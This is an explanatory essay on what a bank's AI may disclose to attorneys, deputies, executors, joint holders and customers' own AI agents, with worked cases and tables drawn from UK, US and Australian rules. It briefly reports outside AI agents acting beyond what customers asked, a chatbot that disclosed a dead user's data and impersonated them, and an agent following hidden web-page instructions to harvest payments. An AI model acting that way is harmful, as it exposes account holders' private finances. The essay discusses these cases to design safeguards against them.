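A joint account holder can see the account because they own it. A delegate owns none of the money, so what they may see depends on what the account holder, a court or a statute allows. A bank's AI can't establish that from the conversation alone, because someone who types "I have power of attorney for Mum" may have the document but be wrong about what it covers.

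### The authority record

A bank can store every delegation as a record with the same few fields, and have its software gate read that record before returning any data. Suppose Ruth helps her mother, Margaret, with the household bills. Her record might look like this:

```
Granted by:   Margaret, the account holder
Granted to:   Ruth, who logs in with her own credentials
Basis:        third-party mandate, signed at a branch
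Accounts:     current account only
May see:      balance, household bills
May do:       pay existing bills, up to £500 a month
Starts:       3 February 2026
Ends:         when Margaret withdraws it, loses the capacity
              to give it, or dies
Revoked by:   Margaret, in the app, by phone or at a branch
```

The record needs separate fields for what a delegate may see and what they may do, because a delegate may need one without the other. An accountant has to read a year of statements but never makes a payment. A neighbour who does the shopping needs a card with £50 on it but doesn't need to see the savings. If the record offered only "full access", the AI would have no reason to withhold details of the savings from the neighbour.

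The "ends" field is the hardest to keep accurate, because it usually depends on events outside the bank. Margaret's doctor won't ring the bank to say that she can no longer manage her money. So the record should include the date when someone last confirmed the "ends" field.

The table applies the same fields to five kinds of delegate. The entries for mandates, attorneys and deputies follow the usual position in England and Wales. The account holder's death normally ends the delegate's authority too.

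| Delegate | Proof the bank needs | Usually outside the authority | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised card user | The holder's request and the user's identity | The holder's other spending, income and debts | The holder removes the user |
| Holder of a third-party mandate | A form signed by the customer, and the delegate's identity | Accounts the form doesn't name, new borrowing | Withdrawal, or the customer's loss of capacity |
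| Attorney under a lasting power | The registered document and the attorney's identity | Large gifts, and anything the document excludes | Revocation while the customer has capacity, or a court order |
| Court-appointed deputy or guardian | The sealed court order and the deputy's identity | Any power the order doesn't give | Expiry, a new order, or the person's recovery |
| Secondary user in Australia | The holders' instruction, and existing privileges on the account | Other people's customer data, and the account's sharing setting | Any one holder withdraws the instruction |

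### Card users and mandates

An authorised card user is entitled to the least information, and even telling him how much he can still spend may reveal too much. A son who learns that only £40 of credit remains on his father's account can infer that his father has nearly reached the limit. The bank can avoid this by giving each user a separate spending limit, so that the AI can tell the son what remains of his own allowance without revealing his father's debt.

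A third-party mandate, the written permission that Ruth holds, covers more. But Margaret can give it only while she has the mental capacity to do so, and it lapses if she loses that capacity, which tends to be when the family most needs it. If Ruth tells the AI, "Mum's been getting muddled, so I do everything now," the mandate may have ended, but Margaret could be muddled and still have capacity. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that an adult has capacity, and its test concerns a particular decision at a particular time. Margaret might be unable to compare mortgages but still able to decide that Ruth should pay the gas bill.

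An AI shouldn't make that assessment from one remark. Freezing Ruth's access might leave the gas bill unpaid, while ignoring the remark might let her carry on for years under a permission that no longer exists. The AI should refer the remark to trained staff and tell Ruth how to get authority that lasts.

### Powers of attorney and court appointments

In England and Wales, an ordinary power of attorney also lapses when the person who gave it loses mental capacity, but a lasting power of attorney continues. There are two kinds of lasting power, one for property and financial affairs and one for health and welfare, and only the first gives authority over a bank account. An AI that checked only for a registered power of attorney could give a son access to his mother's account when his document covers only her health and welfare.

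"Registered" is ambiguous. The Office of the Public Guardian, a government agency, must register a lasting power of attorney before anyone can use it, and the bank must then add it to the customer's account. Ruth may say that her power is registered when the Office has registered it but the bank has not yet added it.

As proof, a bank can accept the stamped document, a certified copy or, for more recent powers of attorney, a code that lets it view the details online. A separate program should check the code and write the result into the authority record. A photograph of the document uploaded to a chat is weak evidence, as is an uploaded solicitor's letter.

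The donor chooses when a financial power can start. Margaret may have let Ruth use it as soon as it was registered, in which case Ruth needs Margaret's permission for as long as Margaret has capacity. Or Margaret may have delayed it until she lacks capacity. Either way, a registered power doesn't show that Margaret has lost capacity, and the AI must keep answering her questions. If it sent her to her daughter whenever she asked for her balance, it would be wrongfully withholding her own information from her.

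Once Margaret lacks the capacity to manage her finances, Ruth must act in Margaret's best interests and consider her past wishes. Margaret can no longer give Ruth new permission, and she can revoke the power only if she still has the capacity to revoke it.

If Margaret appointed two attorneys, the record must show whether each may act alone. Even if they have to act together, the AI should normally tell either of them the balance, just as it would tell either holder of a joint account that requires both signatures.

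Many US states have adopted a model law, the Uniform Power of Attorney Act. A power of attorney under the Act survives the donor's incapacity unless the document provides otherwise, and general authority over banking includes receiving statements. The fullest version of the Act gives a bank seven business days to accept a notarised power or ask for further proof, such as a sworn certificate from the attorney. Exceptions apply, for instance when the bank has good reason to doubt the document. Regulation P permits a bank to answer a representative but does not require it to, so in these states the duty comes from the model law.

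If someone loses capacity without having made a lasting power of attorney, a court can appoint a person to manage their money. In England and Wales the Court of Protection appoints a deputy, and in the US state courts appoint guardians or conservators. A deputy has only the powers given in the order, and can't use them for a decision the deputy has reason to think the person can make. Orders vary a good deal, so the record needs more detail than "deputy". Staff should read the order once and record the accounts it covers, its limits and its expiry date, and the model should work from those entries.

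### When the bank loses the document

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5928764* shows how much can depend on whether a bank has recorded a power of attorney. Mr B, who was in poor health and separated from his wife, had obtained a lasting power of attorney and said he had registered it with Lloyds. The bank later confirmed that it wasn't on his account. Lloyds had no reason to doubt that he had visited a branch to have it added, but couldn't explain what had gone wrong.

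In September 2024 Mr B lost his debit card. He rang Lloyds and answered the security questions correctly, but failed the check because his postcode didn't match the bank's records. After a long call, his representative discovered that the bank had changed his address to his wife's new one. The couple still held a joint annuity with another company in the same group, whose system could store only one address for both of them. When someone updated that address, the change spread to Mr B's bank accounts. For two weeks he couldn't cancel or replace the card, and he had to borrow money. The ombudsman upheld the bank's offer of £750.

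An AI would probably have done no better with those records. It would have rejected Mr B for giving his real postcode and found no authority for the representative. If it had then tried to help by saying which address it held, it would have disclosed where Mrs B lived. Lloyds could have caught the missing power earlier by sending Mr B a confirmation that listed what his delegate could see and do. If none arrived, he would have had a reason to ask.

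### A daughter asks about gifts to her brother

Suppose Ruth now has a lasting power of attorney for property and financial affairs, which both the public guardian and the bank have registered. She can act alone, and the document contains no special restrictions. She logs in as herself and asks the bank's AI, "How much has Mum given my brother Daniel since 2021?"

If Margaret still has capacity, what the AI may tell Ruth depends on what Margaret has agreed to. If she has given Ruth a full view of the current account, the AI may list the payments, because Ruth could find them herself. If Margaret agreed only to let Ruth pay the bills, the AI should tell Ruth that her present access doesn't cover past gifts and offer to send Margaret a request for approval, without revealing whether there were any such payments.

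The case for answering is much stronger if Margaret has lost capacity to manage her money. The Mental Capacity Act lets an attorney make gifts to family only on customary occasions, such as birthdays, and only if the amount is reasonable given the donor's means. Ruth needs to know what Margaret usually gave Daniel at Christmas to judge whether to send him the same. The council may also ask about earlier gifts when it works out what Margaret should pay towards her care. The AI can therefore reply that the current account shows four payments of £200 to Daniel, one each December, and one of £5,000 in March 2023.

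The AI shouldn't call these payments gifts, because the bank can see only that money moved. The £5,000 might have been a loan or repaid Daniel for a boiler he bought for his mother. Daniel may also be a customer of the bank, and the AI can't tell Ruth whether he still has the money.

It is better to show an attorney the ordinary entries on the accounts she manages, unless Margaret left an instruction to keep something private. The statute doesn't list which old statements an attorney may read, so the bank has to reason from her duties. A reasonable objection to answering so fully is that Margaret may have kept the £5,000 secret from Ruth on purpose, and Ruth may be asking because she is worried about her inheritance. Asking Ruth for her motive wouldn't help much, since anyone can give a good one. If Margaret did leave an instruction, a person at the bank should decide.

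Changing one fact can change the answer:

| What changes | What the AI should do |
|---|---|
| Ruth has only a health and welfare power | Withhold the payments and explain which kind of power she would need |
| Daniel is also an attorney, and asks what Ruth has paid herself | Tell him, because the payments came from Margaret's account |
| Daniel has no authority and asks the same question | Refuse, without confirming that Ruth is an attorney |
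| Ruth asks to send Daniel another £5,000 | Don't make the payment, and explain that a gift this large generally needs the court's approval |
| The payments came from an account that Margaret held jointly with a friend | Show the entries as Margaret could see them, but nothing else about the friend |

In the fourth row, Ruth is allowed to see everything about the earlier £5,000 transaction but not to repeat it. A delegate can also abuse valid authority, which requires separate safeguards.

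### Secondary users in Australia

Under Australia's Consumer Data Right, a secondary user is someone who can already operate another person's account and has separate permission to send its data to an accredited company. According to the Consumer Data Right guide, a secondary user must be at least 18, have privileges on the account, and be named in an instruction from the account holders. A bank may let one joint holder give this instruction or require all of them to, but it must let any holder withdraw it, including one who didn't give it.

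A secondary user can then start sharing much as a joint holder can, under the same pre-approval or co-approval setting. But their dashboard shows only the sharing they started, and they have no say in the account's sharing setting or in what the holders share. If Ruth were a secondary user and asked an Australian bank's AI which companies received her mother's data, it should list only those she had connected herself. This is a sensible model for other delegates, because it lets the account holder monitor the delegate without letting the delegate monitor the account holder.

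### Personal AI agents in US bank accounts

A customer's own AI agent is also a delegate, but it often has only the customer's password and no authority record. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a 22 October 2026 article for the news site Axios, that major US banks were detecting outside AI agents in customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password, although most banks require people to log in for themselves. Some agents had contacted banks' call centres or appeared to do things the customer hadn't asked for.

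The report relied mostly on unnamed sources and gave no figures for how often this happens. Morgan Stanley said it had not seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Many banks can't tell whether a customer directed what an agent did, so they may not know how often it happens either. Mills told CBS News for *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that "in a lot of cases" the explanation is that a customer handed over a password.

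The banks had already begun to react:

- **24 September:** Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, reported a warning from a group of global banks that shopping agents could expose card details.
- **13 October:** Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that letting any outside agent in would endanger customers and the bank, according to Faridi (2026), in *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*. The block covers logging in as well as acting on an account, and includes agents such as Meta's Muse, as Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, reported.
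- **22 October:** Mills reported that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, and that Bank of America and Citi were restricting them.
- **Late October:** Bank of America emailed customers to ask them not to share passwords with AI agents. Keverenge (2026), in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*, quotes its warning to those who do: "you're responsible for activity resulting from that access."

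*Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported that other large banks were giving similar warnings by late November. A bank can't cancel a customer's legal rights by email, and Keverenge notes that federal protection against unauthorised transfers still applies. But under those rules, a transfer doesn't normally count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The rules define a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and lawyers could argue about whether an AI agent or its maker fits that definition. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation over such questions.

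None of these rules gives a customer her privacy back if the agent passes on what it has read.

Companies that make AI agents are selling the convenience that the banks want to restrict. Keverenge describes OpenAI's Dots, which keep working while their owner is away, and other assistants that carry out tasks across connected apps. The best argument for these agents is that a customer who may read her own statements, or pay an accountant to read them, should be allowed to have a program read them. Banks also have a commercial reason to resist, since an agent could move a customer's savings to a competitor that pays more interest.

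Banks are right to object to customers sharing passwords with AI agents. An agent that uses a customer's password appears in the bank's records as the customer, so the bank can't apply any limits to it, whereas an accountant with a mandate appears as an accountant. But if banks block agents and offer no alternative, customers who want one will have to let it log in as them. According to Mills, most banks have authorised or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not act on it. This does more to prevent theft than to protect privacy, because the agent can still repeat everything it reads.

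### Shared passwords and scoped tokens

Bank of America's *Third Party App/Service Data Sharing* explains that an outside service with a customer's login has the same access to her information as she does. She usually can't choose how much it sees, and it may keep reading after she stops using it. The alternative is a scoped token, a long code that the bank issues to one service for a limited purpose. It typically works like this:

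1. Anna tells her budgeting agent to connect to her bank.
2. The agent sends her to the bank's own login page, where she proves her identity. The agent never sees her password.
3. The bank shows her what the agent wants. She chooses the accounts and the kinds of data.
4. The bank gives the agent a token and stores the limits that go with it.
5. The agent attaches the token to every request. The bank looks up the limits and refuses anything outside them.
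6. When Anna revokes access or the time runs out, the bank stops accepting the token. Her password still works.

The token therefore fills in an authority record that a password leaves blank:

| Field | Shared password | Scoped token |
|---|---|---|
| Granted to | Anyone who has the password | One identified service |
| Accounts | All that Anna can open | Those she selected |
| See or act | Whatever Anna can do online | Only what she approved |
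| Ends | When she changes the password | On a set date, or when she revokes it |
| In the bank's log | Looks like Anna | Shows the service |

Some banks require a second check for large payments, which limits what someone can do with only a password but does less to limit what the agent can read.

Bank of America's *Full Terms* for sharing data through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, contain most of these fields. The customer's consent expires after 365 days unless she renews it, and she can ask to revoke it at any time. Revocation only stops the service from reading more data, and the service may be able to keep the data it already has. The bank may also restrict the service's access without notice.

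The limits must also apply to conversations. Suppose Anna's agent holds a token for her current account and asks the bank's AI whether she could afford a £4,000 holiday. A helpful AI might mention her savings account, which the token doesn't cover. The gate should therefore give the model only the data that the token allows, even though the model could normally see Anna's other accounts.

An agent might also ring the bank without a token and say that it is an AI acting for Anna. The bank's AI should treat it like an unregistered carer, answering general questions and explaining how Anna can connect it properly. If the agent instead claims to be Anna and gives her date of birth and postcode, it may pass the identity check and get more access than it would by telling the truth. The same incentive tempts a daughter to pretend to be her father, and a bank can weaken it by making proper access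 quick to set up.

### Joint accounts linked to a chatbot

A well-designed token still doesn't protect the other holder of a joint account. Rosanna Bellini, an assistant professor at New York University, warns in the university's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts* that linking accounts lets the chatbot build revealing profiles, and that linking a joint or custodial account can expose a spouse's or child's finances without their consent.

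If Ben links the joint account, the company behind the chatbot receives records of Anna's payments, including the one to the clinic. Ben was entitled to see that payment, but in terms of contextual integrity he has created a new information flow, to a new recipient and under terms that Anna never saw. The chatbot may also combine her payments with what Ben has typed about their marriage and guess things that are in neither the statement nor the conversation.

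Ben could show the statement to a friend, and nobody expects a bank to prevent that. A continuing feed is different because the bank operates it and it also sends next month's payments. If the bank issues the token, it can ask Ben separately about joint accounts, leave them out unless he selects them, and show Anna which company receives the data. The bank needs to be able to withhold that notice if one holder may be in danger. If Ben gives the chatbot his password instead, the bank can do none of this, and Anna has no way to find out.

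### What a bank could verify about an agent

"Know your agent" is a label for proposals to give AI agents checkable identities, named after "know your customer", the checks that banks make before opening an account. In general, the agent would present a digitally signed credential, and the bank would verify who operates the agent, which customer it acts for, what that customer has allowed it to do, and whether the permission is still valid. A signature can prove that nobody has altered these details since the issuer signed them, but not that the agent will stay within what the customer allowed.

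Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, address that second problem. Their draft is meant for agents that financial firms deploy themselves, but a bank could ask much the same of an outsider. A profile describes one deployed system, including its model version, tools, credentials and accountable owner, and defines the boundary within which the system is supposed to work reliably:

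```
S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)
```

D is the deployed agent and S(D) is its boundary. For Anna's budgeting agent, the five parts might be:

| Part | Meaning | Anna's agent |
|---|---|---|
| T | How much the agent does on its own, from T0 to T4 | T0, which can read and suggest but not act |
| O | The setting in which it works | Questions about Anna's own current account |
| A⁺ | Kinds of action it may take | Reading balances and payments |
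| A⁻ | Kinds of action it may not take | Paying, changing details, passing data on |
| C | The controls that contain it | A read-only token, a log, a way to cut it off |

The profile adds the evidence for the claim, the minimum standards the agent has met, the issuer, and the conditions under which the claim lapses. An agent that fails a safety standard cannot get a profile, however well it does on average.

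The claim is useful because a test can refute it. The claim is false, for example, if the agent's credentials permit an action outside A⁺. An agent with Anna's password would fail the test even if it had never made a payment, because the password lets it make one.

Hsu and colleagues describe three levels of assurance. A firm can assert a claim from its own evidence, test it in its own environment, or have a qualified independent assessor run the tests. A bank dealing with an outside agent should give most weight to an independent assessment, because the agent's maker has an interest in passing.

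The scheme is hard to apply to consumer agents. A new model version or an extra tool can void or narrow a profile, and makers often change models and tools. A personal agent also does whatever its owner asks, so it is hard to specify its setting in advance. Hsu and colleagues face a similar difficulty with platforms on which a bank's staff build their own agents. They propose certifying a ceiling that software prevents any agent on the platform from exceeding. The maker of a consumer agent could do the same, for instance by guaranteeing that no agent on its service can send one customer's bank data to another user.

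Even a certified agent with a valid token may request something its owner doesn't want. For example, Anna's agent might read a web page and follow hidden instructions to collect her recent payments, and its request to the bank could look normal. For unusually sensitive requests, such as a full year of transactions, the bank could ask Anna to confirm in its own app.

### The unsettled US rules on data access

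US regulators have not settled how far customers' right to their financial data extends to agents. Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires financial institutions to give consumers certain account data on request, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, as the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* explains. The bureau finished a rule in October 2024 that required banks to build ways of sending data to third parties the customer had authorised, and generally prohibited them from charging for it.

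The rule has never taken practical effect. The CFPB reopened it in August 2025, and a federal court in Kentucky suspended its compliance dates that October, according to the bureau's *Personal financial data rights*. When the first deadline passed on 1 April 2026, a court order barred the bureau from enforcing the rule, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026).

For AI agents, the most important question the CFPB reopened is who may request data as a consumer's "representative". The statute covers a consumer's "agents, trustees, or representatives". Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* explains that the 2024 rule included third parties that the customer had authorised, even if they weren't fiduciaries. Bank industry groups want a narrower definition. If the word covered only fiduciaries, Ruth would qualify under her power of attorney, but a company offering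 a budgeting agent might not.

The bureau sent a new proposal to the White House for review in the summer of 2026 but had not published the text by early August (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review*, 2026). Earlier reports suggested that banks would have to answer a certain number of data requests for free and could charge for the rest (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Open banking regulation in 2026*, 2026). New York legislators introduced bills for a state version of the law in March 2026.

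While the federal rule is suspended, a US bank largely decides which agents to admit and on what terms. If a customer asks the bank's AI whether her agent may connect, the AI should explain that policy accurately. It shouldn't tell her that the law forbids the connection when the bank has chosen to block it.

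## What may be disclosed after an account holder dies

A delegate's authority normally ends when the account holder dies. Other people gain rights in stages, first by proving the death and then by proving their role in the estate.

Suppose Margaret dies in England. Her daughter Ruth held a lasting power of attorney for her, and Margaret's will names her son Daniel as executor. Margaret had a current account and a savings account in her own name, and a joint account with her friend Joan. The table shows what the bank's AI could reasonably tell each person. The last row applies to the US, where an account's owner can often name someone to receive the money at death.

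| Who is asking | What they must prove | What the AI may tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Relative or friend who reports the death | Nothing, to give notice | How the process works, but nothing about any account |
| Ruth, the former attorney | Her power no longer counts | The same as any other relative |
| Joan, the surviving joint holder | Her own identity | Everything on the joint account, as before |
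| Daniel, before the grant of probate | The death, the will and his identity | Balances on the day of death |
| Daniel, after the grant | The grant and his identity | Balances and statements for the accounts Margaret owned alone |
| Would-be administrator, if there is no will | The death, their identity and their relationship to Margaret | Balances on the day of death |
| Beneficiary | No proof is enough by itself | To ask the executor |
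| Payee named on a US account | The death and their identity | The balance of that account only |

### Reporting the death

Ruth's power of attorney ends when Margaret dies, even if the bank doesn't yet know. According to the UK government's guidance *When a lasting power of attorney ends*, Ruth must report the death to the Office of the Public Guardian. Until someone tells the bank, her login still works and the AI will keep answering her. Once the bank knows, it should suspend her access, any mandates, and any tokens held by Margaret's own AI agents, which could otherwise keep reading the account for months. If the will had named Ruth as executor, the bank should create a new authority record for her instead of reviving the old one.

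Anyone can report a death to several UK banks at once through the Death Notification Service (Simpson, *Notification service that eases the burden when someone dies*). According to Which?'s *New service notifies banks of a loved one's death* (2018), the form requires the dead person's full name, date of birth, date of death and last address. Account numbers are optional, because the banks try to find every account, including ones the family didn't know about.

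The Death Notification Service is very useful to an executor, but it can reveal where the dead person banked. According to one of its leaflets, a firm that finds a live account contacts the person who reported the death within 10 working days, with next steps for the particular products. Anyone who reports Margaret's death can therefore learn from a reply that she was a customer, or infer from the lack of one that she probably wasn't. UK Finance's *Financial services industry launches Death Notification Service* mentions identification checks on the notices, but a curious neighbour who proves his identity still isn't entitled to know where Margaret banked. An AI that takes a notice should send the same acknowledgement whether or not there is an account, and say nothing more specific until staff have checked the person's role.

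### Before and after the grant of probate

Probate is the legal right to deal with a dead person's estate. According to The Gazette's *What is the difference between an executor and an administrator?*, an executor's authority comes from the will, and the grant of probate confirms it. An administrator has no such authority until the court issues a document called letters of administration.

If there is no will, the husband, wife or civil partner normally has the first claim to apply to administer the estate, even after a separation, followed by adult children. The government's guide *Applying for probate* adds that an unmarried partner can't apply. The wife a man left long ago may therefore be able to apply when the woman he lived with for twenty years can't. The AI shouldn't infer authority from a shared address.

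Applicants must estimate the value of the estate before they apply, and the grant then usually takes up to 12 weeks. If the bank refused to tell Daniel any balances until he had the grant, he would struggle to apply for it. The bank should therefore release information before it releases money. The balances on the day of death are enough for most applications, though Daniel may also need older statements, because gifts made in the seven years before the death can affect inheritance tax.

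Banks set their own rules for releasing money without a grant. HSBC UK generally asks for one for sums above £50,000 if there is a will and £25,000 if there isn't, and may ask for one below those limits. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, a bank may accept the death certificate, any will, identification and a signed indemnity for smaller sums. An indemnity is a promise to cover the bank's loss if it pays the wrong person.

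An AI can accidentally disclose account details when it applies these limits. If it told an unverified caller, "You will need probate for this account," it would reveal that the account exists and probably that it holds more than the limit. The AI should give the published limits and explain that staff will confirm what the bank needs after checking the documents. Telling the caller whether the account could cover a £4,000 funeral bill would also reveal information about the balance.

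After the grant, Daniel can deal with the sole accounts much as his mother could. The AI still has to check the name on the grant, because a will can name several executors and some may choose not to act. An executor who has reserved the right to apply later isn't on the grant yet. Beneficiaries should ask the executor for account information, even though the will becomes a public record and a granddaughter can read that Margaret left her £5,000. Daniel may still need statements for tax or a dispute after he closes the accounts, so the bank should keep the record of his authority.

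In a 2025 review of how UK banks handle bereavement and powers of attorney, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that customers commonly had to repeat themselves to different staff, and that banks lost some cases in their systems. Some people went for long periods without access to money for essential bills. An AI could help by opening one case and passing it on with the documents attached, provided each person can see only their own part of it.

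### Joint accounts and small estates

Jointly owned money passes automatically to the surviving owners unless the owners have agreed otherwise. Telford & Wrekin Council notes that a bank may need only a death certificate to transfer the money to the joint holder. Joan should therefore have uninterrupted access to information about the joint account. But being the surviving joint owner does not entitle her to information about Margaret's savings.

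Daniel needs one figure from the joint account for inheritance tax, even though its money bypasses the estate. Kingsley Napley explains that this is the balance at death with accrued interest, which the executor divides by the number of holders to get the dead person's share. Daniel has no claim to see what Joan spends afterwards. If he says that Margaret added Joan only to help with the shopping, he is disputing who owns the money, and the AI should pass the dispute to staff without taking a side.

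In the US, a payee named on an account generally has no right to the money while the owner is alive, so the AI shouldn't tell her that the owner has named her. After the owner dies, she can collect the money directly, and the AI may tell her about that account but not the owner's others.

US states also have simplified procedures for small estates. Under California's Probate Code, for example, heirs can use a sworn statement to collect certain property without a full probate case if 40 days have passed since the death and the estate is worth no more than $208,850, the limit for deaths since April 2025. Because no judge has checked the statement, bank staff need to read it before the AI treats anyone as entitled. A bank can block the procedure by refusing to give heirs any figures, since they need to know what the estate is worth to use it.

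### Privacy law stops, but secrecy continues

*Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) points out that privacy laws such as the GDPR generally don't protect dead people. Daniel can't use a subject access request to get his mother's data, and a leak that concerned only her wouldn't be a personal data breach. But her statements also name living people, including Joan and Daniel, whom the law still protects.

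The duty of confidence comes from the bank's contract instead, and in *Tournier*, Lord Justice Bankes thought it continued after a customer closed an account. Lawyers usually take it to survive death too. Margaret's rights under the contract pass to her personal representative, so Daniel can consent to a disclosure the bank would otherwise have to refuse. If the bank's software removed every privacy restriction when it marked a customer as dead, the AI could breach this duty while complying with the GDPR.

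The duty gives Margaret little protection from Daniel, who may discover a secret debt or relationship from the statements. He needs the records to do his job, so the bank can't sensibly hide them from him. The AI can at least answer his question without pointing out payments that look revealing.

### The US model law on digital assets

The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015) is a model law on who may see a person's electronic records after death or incapacity. Triage Cancer's *Estate Planning State Laws* lists the states that have enacted versions of it, such as Arizona in 2016 and Arkansas in 2017. The model law covers personal representatives and other fiduciaries, so relatives without such a role have to rely on other laws.

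The Act ranks the possible sources of a dead user's wishes:

1. **An online tool:** a setting, separate from the terms of service, in which the user says who may or may not see their records. It overrides a contrary will if the user could change the setting at any time.
2. **A will, trust, power of attorney or other record:** this counts if the user left no instruction through an online tool.
3. **The terms of service:** these apply if the user gave no other direction.

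If the terms don't address the question either, the Act's default rules apply. An executor can get the content of the user's communications only if the user consented or a court orders it. He can get other digital records, including a "catalogue" of whom the user communicated with and when, unless the user prohibited it or a court directs otherwise. In both cases he must send a written request, the death certificate, and either his letter of appointment or the small-estate document. The commission's comments exclude instant messages as a form of request, so he probably can't make the request through a bank's chat window.

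Online bank statements are digital records under the Act, but the money in the account is not. According to the comments on the Act, a firm may not refuse to give a fiduciary online records, just as it may not refuse to give them paper ones.

### A dead customer's conversations with an AI

The model law doesn't mention AI chatbots, so what may be disclosed depends largely on whether conversations with them count as content. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that they do under the Stored Communications Act, the US law that limits what communications providers may disclose. Courts have long treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications, even though a computer is at the other end. Pfefferkorn was writing about police warrants, but the model law takes its definition of content from the same body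 of federal law. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel of lawyers who agreed that the Stored Communications Act probably covers many AI chatbots.

On that reading, Daniel would need Margaret's consent or a court order to get her ChatGPT conversations. Pfefferkorn's reading is the stronger one because the statutory definition doesn't require a second person, though an opponent could point to the commission's comment that electronic communications are "between private parties", since a chatbot isn't a party. Daniel would learn little from the catalogue, which would contain only the dates and times when Margaret used the chatbot.

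OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* explains how to stop charges and request deletion of the account after a user dies, but gives heirs no procedure for getting the conversations. ChatGPT also lets users name a Trusted Contact, whom OpenAI may alert to a possible risk of self-harm. That person receives no transcripts, so a user who names one hasn't specified who may read the conversations after the user's death.

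Conversations with a bank's own AI may have less protection. The Act's definition of content covers only firms that provide a communications or computing service to the public, and US courts have held that an airline doesn't become such a provider by selling tickets on its website. A bank could make the same argument about its assistant. If that argument succeeded, the conversations might count as other digital records, which executors can get by default.

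If Anna died and Ben was her executor, he might be able to read her question about leaving their joint account. A bank could prevent this with an online tool that lets customers keep their conversations from their executors. The bank should also decide what happens to conversations that a customer has hidden but the bank has kept. The Act doesn't require a firm to disclose what a user deleted, even if the firm could recover it, but it is unclear whether hiding counts as deleting.

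### A son asks whether there were other accounts

Suppose a man tells a bank's AI that his father died on Sunday. He gives his father's name and date of birth, says he knows about the current account, and asks whether his father had any other accounts.

The AI can offer brief condolences and record the death, along with its date, the father's last address and the son's contact details. It can explain that the bank will search for every account in the father's name and share the results with whoever has authority over the estate. It can also ask whether there is a will and whom it names as executor, list the documents the bank accepts, and offer a transfer to the bereavement team. None of this requires access to the father's record. If the tool that logs a death returns only a reference number, the AI receives no account details that it could disclose.

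The son may reply that he is the executor and only wants a yes or no. The AI should tell him how to send the will and his identification, and that staff can answer once they have checked them. It shouldn't say that it "can't discuss the savings account" or that it can see only the current account, since he may have been guessing that the current account exists. If he asks whether probate is worth the trouble, the AI can give him the published limits.

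The son may wait several days to learn that his father had no other account. This delay is a real drawback, and the bank can shorten it by checking documents quickly. Relaxing the rule for people who sound bereaved would mostly help impostors.

In a small preliminary test of two consumer chatbots, van Kempen and colleagues found that ChatGPT refused to disclose a dead user's personal data, while Replika, a companion chatbot, disclosed personal and financial information and agreed to impersonate the dead person. Neither was a bank's system, so the test shows only that a bank can't assume its own chatbot will refuse.

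### False reports of death

The son's father might also be alive. Someone might falsely report a death to find out where a person banks, to obtain balances by posing as an executor, or to have letters sent to a new address. An angry former partner might only want the bank to freeze the account.

In England and Wales anyone can order a copy of a death certificate, so having one isn't good evidence of a person's role in the estate. After probate, an impostor can also read the will and learn the executor's name. The bank therefore has to separately check the death, the executor's appointment and the identity of the person asking. The FCA has suggested that banks could verify deaths electronically, which would spare families from sending certificates and make forged ones less useful.

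Until the bank has verified a reported death, the AI should not disclose any information because of the report or change any contact details. Freezing the account immediately would stop a relative from emptying it with the dead person's card, but it would also let any caller cut off a living customer's access to their money by falsely reporting a death. A reasonable compromise is to block new payees and unusually large payments for a short time while regular bill payments continue. Meanwhile, the bank can try to reach the customer at the phone number and address it already has, wording any letter so that it wouldn't distress a widow who opened it.

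If the father then logs in and passes a strong identity check, staff can cancel the report and lift the restrictions. If he asks who reported him dead, the AI should pass the question to the fraud team, because the report may have been a mix-up between two customers with the same name or may have come from someone he has reason to fear.

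## Disclosure when coercion or financial abuse is suspected

An abusive partner or relative can pass a bank's ordinary checks without lying. Ben may prove his identity, own the account he asks about, and sit beside Anna while she asks about hers. A son who takes his mother's savings may hold a valid power of attorney. Economic abuse means controlling, exploiting or sabotaging another person's money or the things it buys. UK law has recognised it as a form of domestic abuse since 2021.

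The ordinary rules assume that people act freely, but Ben may have made Anna log in, and she may have agreed to share her data while he watched. The AI also cannot simply ask her whether she is safe, because Ben may be reading the screen and would learn from the question what the bank suspects.

### What victims told the US regulator

Bhattacharya, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Shortchanged*, looked for abuse by partners in 2.7 million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. About 974,000 included the customer's description of what had happened. The researchers, from JPMorgan Chase and Cornell University, first searched for a term for a partner within ten words of a term for financial abuse. They read the 1,179 matches and kept 288. Software then grouped complaints with similar meanings, and the researchers read samples from the groups that contained the most known cases.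 After six rounds they had 513 complaints describing abuse, or 464 after removing duplicates and resubmissions.

A third of the 513 complaints (169) did not contain both kinds of search term. Only one person described the experience as "financial abuse", so a bank's AI that relied on customers using such words would miss almost everyone affected.

| What the abuser did | Complaints, out of 464 |
|---|---|
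| Opened a current or credit account in the victim's name | 186 |
| Failed to pay what they owed, such as child support | 141 |
| Stole the victim's identity | 53 |
| Made fraudulent chargebacks through the victim's account | 11 |
| Requested the victim's credit report without permission | 6 |
| Filed for bankruptcy without the victim's knowledge | 6 |
| Kept the victim out of an account | 4 |

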